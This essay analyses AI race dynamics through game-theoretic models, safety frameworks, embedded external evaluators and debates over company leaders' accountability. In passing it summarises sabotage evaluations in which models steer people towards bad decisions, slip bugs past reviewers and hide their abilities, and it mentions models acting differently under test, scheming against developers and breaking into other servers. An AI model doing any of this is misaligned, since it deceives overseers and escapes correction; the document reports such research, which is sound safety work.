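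### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

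A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has to weigh two effects of cutting its precautions slightly. It becomes more likely to win, but it also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

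safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at total safety if the answer is more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. More teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions. A higher μ means more precautions, because ability then counts for more in the race and cutting corners gains less.

The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2:

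| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes things worse because it lets teams see when cutting corners would help them win. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. A team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, which is worrying when the leading AI companies are only months apart.

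Extra teams nearly always increase the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Then only the weaker teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The model also undermines the excuse in a way the paper doesn't discuss. Every team in the model could truthfully say that another would build the AI, because somebody always does, but a team that drops out can still make everyone safer. In the no-information case with maximum enmity, going from five teams to four cuts the risk from 60% to 50%, because the remaining teams take more care.

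A company could reply that it is more careful than the others, so its departure would be a loss. The model doesn't allow for that, because its teams differ in ability but not in conscience, and they all respond to competition in the same way. To argue this, a company has to show that the pressure affects it less than it affects its rivals. One way would be to have very low enmity toward them, as OpenAI implied it did when it promised in its Charter to help a careful rival that was close to AGI.

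The finding about information concerns capabilities rather than dangers, so it is not an argument against public warnings in general. But some warnings reveal both. A company that reports how its agents broke into another firm's servers also tells competitors how capable those agents are.

### A race between two states

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. A newer model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), allows for a catastrophe that is worse than losing. This preprint, which comes mainly from KU Leuven, is about countries rather than companies and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence, so they have a stake in showing that a pause is realistic.

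In the model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk that it loses control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. A pausing state runs no such risk but is less likely to win. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing the race safely is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
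- The cost of losing control is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty covers whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. When it is high, being ahead is less of a guarantee of winning.

Different combinations lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the states do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe would cost too much to risk |
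| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford to be careful, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with low uncertainty (0.1 on the preprint's scale), the preprint's formulas make racing each state's best choice if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds is the Trust outcome. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller advantage makes restraint easier. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

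The same formulas show why a state might doubt that pausing alone is worthwhile. If one of two equal states pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the overall risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. This result supports the excuse much more than the 2013 model does, mainly because a racing state here runs the same 15% risk however much competition it faces. How much good one developer's restraint does therefore depends heavily on how its rivals respond.

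A pause is also more attractive in this model than it would be in practice, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. This outcome is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium in which nobody gets the technology. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out several other complications, including additional countries, domestic politics and the possibility that the loser keeps building.

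They argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. But this evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. Trump's view is that whoever wins AI wins. That is evidence against their claim, because in the model it pushes the winner's advantage towards its maximum.

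Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, applies the model to Amodei's September essay. He calls the essay a "Subversion document" because it asks America to slow down while using export controls to stop China from catching up. He objects that a greater fear of catastrophe makes a laggard stop racing, but having fewer chips does not.

Sinha is right about the laggard's incentives. In the model, a larger gap makes the weaker state more willing to gamble, since it has little chance of winning safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar effect in a repeated game where unsafe moves took players forward one and a half times as fast as safe ones. But he overlooks that a larger gap also makes the laggard less likely to win, which lowers the overall risk of catastrophe. With a gap of 0.2 in the example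 above, a laggard racing against a paused leader wins 38% of the time, and the overall catastrophe risk is 5.7%. Doubling the gap cuts these figures to 8% and 1.1%. Export controls could therefore make it less dangerous for America to slow down, even if they don't persuade China to stop.

### "We will stop if others do"

A developer that builds only because others would has an obvious alternative, which is to promise to stop if they do. Whether it would be rational to keep that promise depends on how bad the developer thinks a catastrophe would be. These are the payoffs to one of two equal players, using the same assumptions as before:

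| What happens | Payoff if losing control costs 1 | Payoff if losing control costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| I race and the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| I pause and the other races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

In both columns, the players do better if both pause than if both race. At a cost of 1, however, each player does best by racing while the other pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pause is worth little unless somebody can punish those who break it. At a cost of 3, neither player wants to break a joint pause, and pausing is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is at least about 48% likely to pause.

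The promise is therefore most believable from people who think that losing control would be much worse than losing the race. Amodei and the other leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction have publicly said that the stakes are about that high. If they mean it, they should be easier to reassure than a company that expects AI to be safe. But a company may weigh the risks differently, because its investors receive the profits from racing while the whole world would suffer in a catastrophe. There are also more than two companies, and each has to trust all the others.

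Three companies could each sincerely promise to stop if the other two did, and keep that promise for years while building at full speed. To stop, they need either an agreement that takes effect for everyone at once or one company willing to stop first.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for pausing before competitors do. He was replying to a post by Scott Alexander, which he thinks attacked too crude a version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company stops training more capable models and moves the people involved to alignment and product work. The company decides what counts as a pause, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If the others don't follow, it starts training again, so it would risk some of its lead but wouldn't leave the field for good.

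Irving also disputes that conditional promises are easier to get than a pause. To honour one, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and he doubts that companies tend to do that. His own plan doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a company that stops still has to judge whether any of its rivals have stopped too. But the rivals would at least have seen it stop, which is better evidence of its intentions than a promise.

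A developer that sincerely argues "someone else would build it" should be able to say which competitors would have to stop before it did, what would count as stopping, and how others could check that it had stopped too. It should also welcome rules that bind all its competitors equally, even if they cost it money, because such rules would remove its stated reason for building.

If a developer's only reason to build a system is that a rival would build it anyway, that reason can justify keeping up with the rival but not racing ahead. A developer that would continue even if everyone else stopped has some other reason, perhaps the benefits of AI or the money, and should defend its decision on those grounds.

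## Can a leading developer make its competitors safer?

Even if rivals would build powerful AI just as soon without Anthropic, Anthropic could do good by staying in business if its example made them more careful. Much of the influence claim depends on this effect, because a company that improves only its own models can do little about its competitors' models. The effect on rivals also affects how much a developer can speed up the race before it does net harm.

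### How the race to the top should work

In his November essay, Amodei says that the "race to the top" does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It means showing that responsible practices are possible and relying on "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He describes several ways this can happen:

- Once a few recruits have told the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always take more interest in it.
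- Customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on competitors.
- Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.
- Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens implicitly. That also makes it hard to check. He does not name the practice that attracted the recruits, calling it only "X", or say which company copied what. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates praise X partly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

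The pressure also depends on what outsiders can see. A rival that wants to stop losing candidates has to look as if it has adopted X, which may be much easier than adopting it. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, but they have less reason to pay extra to reduce a risk they share with everyone else. Published techniques should spread easily if they cost little and don't slow anyone down. Unlike the other routes, public analysis of risk can lead to laws that bind companies with no wish to be safer.

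Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Leading gives a company more influence, but it also speeds up the field.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's best-known attempt to set an example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put the models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Higher levels required stronger security and safeguards. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

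OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. The company planned to score models on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to stop developing any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Meta and xAI promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks, and that they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. In February 2025, around the time of the next summit, Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft.

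The frameworks are so similar that they are unlikely to have been developed independently. But Anthropic wasn't the only possible source. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, was promoting such policies to the whole industry and published its own description of them a week after Anthropic published its policy. The British government was also asking leading companies to publish their safety policies, including those on "responsible capability scaling", before its Bletchley Park summit that November.

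Anthropic probably led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish safety frameworks sooner than they would have otherwise. Its example is a weaker explanation for Meta and xAI, which took 17 months and published theirs only after promising governments that they would. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Legislators could write that law more easily because several companies already had one, which supports the claim that a leading developer can make its competitors safer.

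### The exceptions spread too

Anthropic's promise to pause became weaker over the same period. In the 2023 version, Anthropic imagined loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. This made the replaceability claim part of the policy, because Anthropic's reason was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

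OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. It said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, it promised to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models.

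Weaker safety practices can also spread from a leading developer to its competitors. OpenAI followed Anthropic's exception within about six months, and had followed its original policy within three. In both cases, the evidence that OpenAI imitated Anthropic is that the ideas were similar and the delay was short, so anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of the frameworks should also hold it partly responsible for the spread of the loopholes.

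The rewrite also suggests that followers influence leaders. If Anthropic will stop only when it is well ahead, its least careful serious competitor can prevent it from stopping by keeping up. The leading companies are only months apart, so that condition may seldom allow a pause. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and describes the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

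A reasonable defence of the rewrite is that a pledge a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, and that outsiders may learn more from regular reports than from a promise about an event that might never happen. METR has reviewed several of the Risk Reports. Amodei also says in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But he leaves that judgement to Anthropic, whereas the 2023 policy at least committed the company to a test that others could read in advance.

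### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators used to have far less access and often tested a finished model shortly before its release. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had tried out informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had received some non-public access, but had no formal arrangements with them.

Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a model may do serious damage while a company is using it internally, and that much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

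On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and called on governments to make other frontier developers accept embedded evaluators too.

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) covered both men's calls for caution that afternoon. Within a week, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had also backed embedding outsiders, judging by posts cited in an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how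 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that phrase doesn't specify how much the evaluator can see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

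The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The METR details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Apollo details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

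| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, tested on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Relevant code, data, training results and unfinished models, though OpenAI may withhold some material |
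| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing | No prior approval needed, and Anthropic can remove only narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators may explain publicly how redactions affected their work. Apollo faces a further restriction. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

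OpenAI's other assessors have narrower or different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

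He says the four are good choices and is glad OpenAI brought them in at all, but he thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's answer that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". That is plausible for a pilot, but it would be more reassuring if OpenAI had said when employee-like access would begin.

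A dispute over three dismissals makes the limits on conversations more important. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way, evaluators will learn less if employees think that talking to them could get them fired.

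Anthropic's arrangement has gaps too. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. METR is also the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish its results.

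Access alone doesn't give an evaluator any power over the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The announced jobs are to investigate and report, so Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what to do about a bad finding.

### Who picks the evaluators?

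Conrad Stosz, who used to head the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a more basic objection. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, he says that AI companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves, and aren't asking for more oversight by government agencies.

The first half of this is too sweeping. Amodei volunteered to have embedded evaluators and, in the same essay, asked governments to require them. The legislation he proposed in November also includes them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan to make third-party safety reviews compulsory.

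The second half describes the present system accurately. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors and agreed the terms with them. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. It wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest.

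A company can influence the results of an evaluation even when the evaluator is honest. It can choose an organisation whose methods it likes, or assign an interesting question that is unlikely to produce an embarrassing answer. To prevent this, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, asks for several independent organisations at each company, full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also asks that evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged staff. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to providing this access, but OpenAI's terms for Apollo do not.

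Stosz signed the letter, chairs the group that published it, and heads governance at Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as an assessor. His organisation therefore gains from the arrangement he criticises, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

If the leader designs the oversight, its competitors will copy the leader's blind spots along with its good practices. A race to the top could then stop at whatever standard the leading companies find tolerable.

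### Why did OpenAI follow?

Altman answered Amodei within hours and used the same idea of employee-like access, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But OpenAI had other reasons to give evaluators access, and some of them might have led it to create a similar programme without Anthropic's influence.

OpenAI had already let outside organisations investigate the Hugging Face incident before Amodei wrote his essay. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI earlier to test whether training could stop models from scheming against their developers.

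Illinois also passed a law in July that will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that the EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Companies that expected to need auditors had a reason to practise working with them. But the Illinois audits were more than a year away and concern compliance, so the law can't explain why Altman's promise was broader or why he made it that Saturday.

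ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act. In the supporting sentence, OpenAI says only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the programme. He finds it telling that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. California also sued OpenAI in November over dozens of alleged losses of control, but the company had said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

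People and ideas also move between companies for reasons other than competition. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, founded an auditing institute in January 2026. He and 47 co-authors argued that credible audits need deep access to non-public information. Outsiders had already been making the proposal that Amodei backed with his company's reputation.

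His pledge is a good explanation for the timing and wording of Altman's, but it explains less about what OpenAI did next. A public promise is enough to impress journalists and recruits, and OpenAI made one on the first day. The programme appeared two months later and gave evaluators less than OpenAI had promised. If competition for reputation were strong enough to make companies copy the substance of a pledge, it should have narrowed that gap. The criticism OpenAI received in November may still narrow it, particularly since its assessors can now compare their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

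### If the "top" isn't high enough

Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is a poor one. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and it draws others into both races. He regards even Anthropic's practices as "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic's competitors will copy inadequate precautions and have less time to find better ones.

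The bargain reduces risk only if the benefit of better practices outweighs the harm of a faster race. In an invented example, if better practices cut every developer's risk of catastrophe by 10% but a faster race raises it by 20%, the risk ends up at 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what it was. Practices would have to cut the risk by a sixth to offset the added speed. A "top" that is far from safe could still pass this test if it improves enough on what rivals would have done. But the more danger remains at the top, the more valuable extra time becomes, and the harder it is to justify giving any up.

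The best reply is that companies can also compete to show restraint. In November Amodei proposed laws that would limit the speed of AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he says Anthropic has begun to follow his proposed principles voluntarily. In September he had called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If competitors copied Anthropic's restraint along with its safety tests, the race to the top would reduce the acceleration that worries Mowshowitz.

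A leading developer could make its competitors safer, but neither the scaling policies nor the evaluators are an example of this. Companies published thresholds and gave evaluators access, but kept building. The promise to pause was the part of the 2023 policy that could have delayed them significantly. OpenAI and Anthropic both added exceptions to their versions of that promise, and Anthropic later dropped its own.

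Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's concession that a company can lead by example from second place. The history of the scaling policy supports him. Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI copied the approach in the autumn of 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the top of Epoch AI's index throughout. A company far behind would probably have had less influence, because the leaders would not have been competing with it for the same recruits and customers. But Anthropic did not need the most capable model to set its most widely copied example, which weakens the case for accepting the extra acceleration that comes with being first.

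## Do company leaders owe their critics a public answer?

A company can set its competitors a good example without explaining itself to the people it puts at risk. Some critics think its leaders personally owe those people an explanation, and that the leaders should give it in front of someone who thinks the company is wrong.

People argued about this at length in the comments under a technical post on tests that Anthropic released on 18 October 2024. The tests examined whether an AI model could sabotage the people overseeing it. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, Duvenaud, Benton and colleagues (2024) had models try to steer people towards bad business decisions, slip bugs past a reviewer, hide their own abilities and pass harmful conversations off as harmless. The model planting bugs succeeded about 10% of the time when Claude 3 Opus was the reviewer, and about 1% when the reviewer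 was the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that minimal precautions were enough for those models, but that developers would probably need stronger ones soon.

In the comments on *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, someone asked what the leading companies' plan was if humans would lose control of AI by default. The person found it hard to believe that so many people would work on safety if they expected to fail. "Not cynical enough!" replied a commenter called Ben. He wrote that basically none of the companies' leaders had published a justification for risking everyone's lives while getting rich, "never mind argued with critics". The two went on to disagree politely.

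### Power that nobody granted

Ben compares his boss's power to fire him, which he consented to by taking the job, with parents' power over their children. Children never agree to that power, so people expect parents to use it with special care. Customers and workers can refuse to deal with most businesses, but if a company builds something that might kill everyone, nobody can refuse a share of the danger. Ben thinks the company's leaders owe everyone at risk basic respect, which includes hearing their objections and answering them.

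Ben's request is fairly small. He wants each leader to publicly debate a serious critic, at least once, about why the company is developing frontier AI and whether it will end well. The critics he suggests include Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about misaligned AI long before most researchers took the idea seriously. His opponent complained that critics can call any amount of safety work too little. Ben replied that people can always ask for more, but that doesn't make this request unreasonable.

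Ben's claim that the leaders had given no justification was too strong even in 2024, because Anthropic had published *Core views on AI safety* the year before. His opponent also mentioned OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* and *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI. Ben answered that neither responded to people who expect disaster by default. His opponent reasonably thought it unfair to fault an essay about benefits for leaving out the risks, but the leaders still needed to answer the critics' arguments somewhere. In his 2026 essays, Amodei explains much more directly why he is building AI, so the part of Ben's complaint that holds up best is that leaders don't argue with their critics.

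Consent is also a harder standard to apply than Ben suggests. Drivers and airlines endanger bystanders who never agreed to it, but nobody expects them to hold debates, because licences, inspections and courts deal with those risks. A leader's personal duty to answer matters most where such institutions are missing. Ben thought they were missing for AI, since developers faced no criminal penalties, fines or international sanctions for risking extinction. By the end of 2026, California and Illinois had passed laws covering the largest developers, and California was suing OpenAI. Those laws make the companies more accountable, but people still can't opt out of the risk.

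### Does it matter who answers?

Ben's opponent thinks arguments matter and it makes no difference who voices them. If someone has shown that a danger won't arise, a chief executive adds nothing by repeating the explanation. Chief executives hire specialists to answer critics, and the specialists do reply. DeepMind's alignment researchers have responded to Yudkowsky's arguments, and Anthropic has a team that stress-tests its alignment proposals, led by someone who had long been active on LessWrong.

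The two then argued using analogies about kings. Ben imagined peasants who are beaten by the royal guards and want the king himself to answer for it. He argued that hearing a man in the next pub defend the king's choices doesn't help them. His opponent imagined a king who wants to vaccinate everyone, a council of wise people who believe the vaccine will kill them, and other wise people who rebut the council. He argued that if the king publicly said only that he agreed with the rebuttal, he would add nothing to the case for vaccination. It also wouldn't matter if one of the people making the rebuttal turned out to be the king in disguise.

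This is correct about the vaccine's safety. But the story also assumes that the king follows the plan his defenders describe, and his subjects can't tell whether he does. A leader who endorses an argument in public gives people something to hold him to. If OpenAI said it was safe to continue because it monitored its models in a particular way, and that method then failed, OpenAI would have to explain why it was still continuing.

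Researchers usually can't make that kind of commitment. Ben noted that one of the DeepMind replies included an explicit disclaimer that it didn't represent the company's leadership. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model*, by a co-author of Anthropic's sabotage tests, likewise offers personal thoughts that are not "a reflection of Anthropic's views". Such disclaimers let researchers speak freely, but readers still don't know what the company thinks.

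Specialists are also the wrong people to answer some questions. They can explain whether a safety test works, but they don't decide how much risk of extinction is acceptable or what would make the company stop. A leader could reasonably leave technical disputes to the staff and still owe the public a personal answer on those two points.

### Do leaders who share the danger need watching?

A disaster would also kill the leaders and their families, and their money would not save them. They are like the king in the vaccine story, who takes the same injection as everyone else. Ben's opponent thinks this shared danger gives them a much better reason to be careful than any debate could.

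In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), Radford Neal also suggests that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk might make better decisions in an emergency than a corporate bureaucracy in which no individual can change the decision. Zuckerberg controls Meta and Musk controls xAI, and as far as Neal knows, neither wants to die.

However, people who share a danger may not have the same reasons to accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would accept a 10% chance of dying for the wealth and fame of building powerful AI first, while most people would accept only 1% for the benefits they expect. A project with a 5% chance of killing everyone would then seem worthwhile to the leader but too dangerous to most people.

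Neal is also describing an emergency that everybody can recognise, whereas Ben worries about slower dangers. Ben says thousands of people won't keep taking a medicine that kills within a week, but a ruler who stood to profit could persuade himself to approve one that killed ten years later. He adds that people usually face more pressure to rationalise when the stakes are higher.

His examples don't show this. One is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He asks how many of its roughly 25,000 employees would have put the chance of fraud and collapse above 10%. But most of them probably knew nothing about the fraud, so they were ignorant rather than self-deceived. He also mentions politicians whose pandemic policies hurt everyone, including themselves. His opponent replies that few politicians die of their own policies, whereas a developer who expected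 extinction would expect to lose everything. The opponent concludes that most people who build AI must believe things will turn out fine.

They are partly talking about different stakes. Having a lot to lose by being wrong gives someone a reason to think carefully, but having a lot to give up by changing his mind gives him a reason not to. The head of a frontier developer has a lot to lose either way, but he would lose the company and the status immediately if he changed his mind, while the disaster may be years away and may never happen.

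It is also not very reassuring if developers sincerely expect to survive, because successful rationalisation produces sincere beliefs. Ben describes how someone might come to believe this by spending time with people who think mainly about today's models, avoiding anyone who expects disaster, and concentrating on the replaceability claim, which is that others will go ahead anyway. There is good evidence for parts of that claim, but it is also a very convenient belief for anyone who wants to carry on.

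David Krueger, an AI researcher, is more sympathetic to company leaders who believe nothing can defuse the AI race. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, he commended the chief executives for acknowledging the risks. He thinks they are scared of what they are building and want a way to defuse the race, but are wrong to believe there isn't one. He would start by restricting access to the large numbers of chips that training requires. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* also finds that the leaders' concern is probably genuine, but adds that Altman has begun to play down the risk of extinction in public.

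Whether the leaders are making an honest mistake, as Krueger thinks, or believing a comfortable story, as Ben thinks, it would help them to talk regularly with well-informed people who think they should stop. This is a better argument for Ben's proposal than his claim about high stakes.

### What each form of engagement exposes

Ben's opponent also objects that a debate binds nobody. A chief executive could concede every point on stage and then carry on as before. Essays and interviews aren't binding either, so none of these can replace the law, but they differ in how much they force a leader to reveal.

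| Form | Who chooses the questions | Can critics follow up? | What a bad answer puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | The leader | Only by publishing a reply | The leader's reputation |
| Joint letter | Whoever drafts it | Only by publishing a reply | Little, since many people share one short text |
| Interview | The interviewer | Only through the interviewer | The leader's reputation |
| Sworn testimony | Lawmakers | Only if they are witnesses too | Prosecution for lying, but not for being vague |
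| UN Security Council briefing | Mostly the speaker | Governments can respond, but outside critics usually can't | The leader's reputation with governments |
| Researcher's forum reply | Anyone on the forum | Yes, at length | The researcher's reputation |
| Direct debate | The opponent and the moderator | Yes, immediately | The leader's reputation |

Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 shows how much a critic's presence can add. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his worst nightmare, suggesting it might be the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies who was testifying beside him, remarked that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Two months later, Amodei testified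 alongside Bengio and Russell, two of the critics on Ben's list, but the senators asked the questions, so it wasn't a debate.

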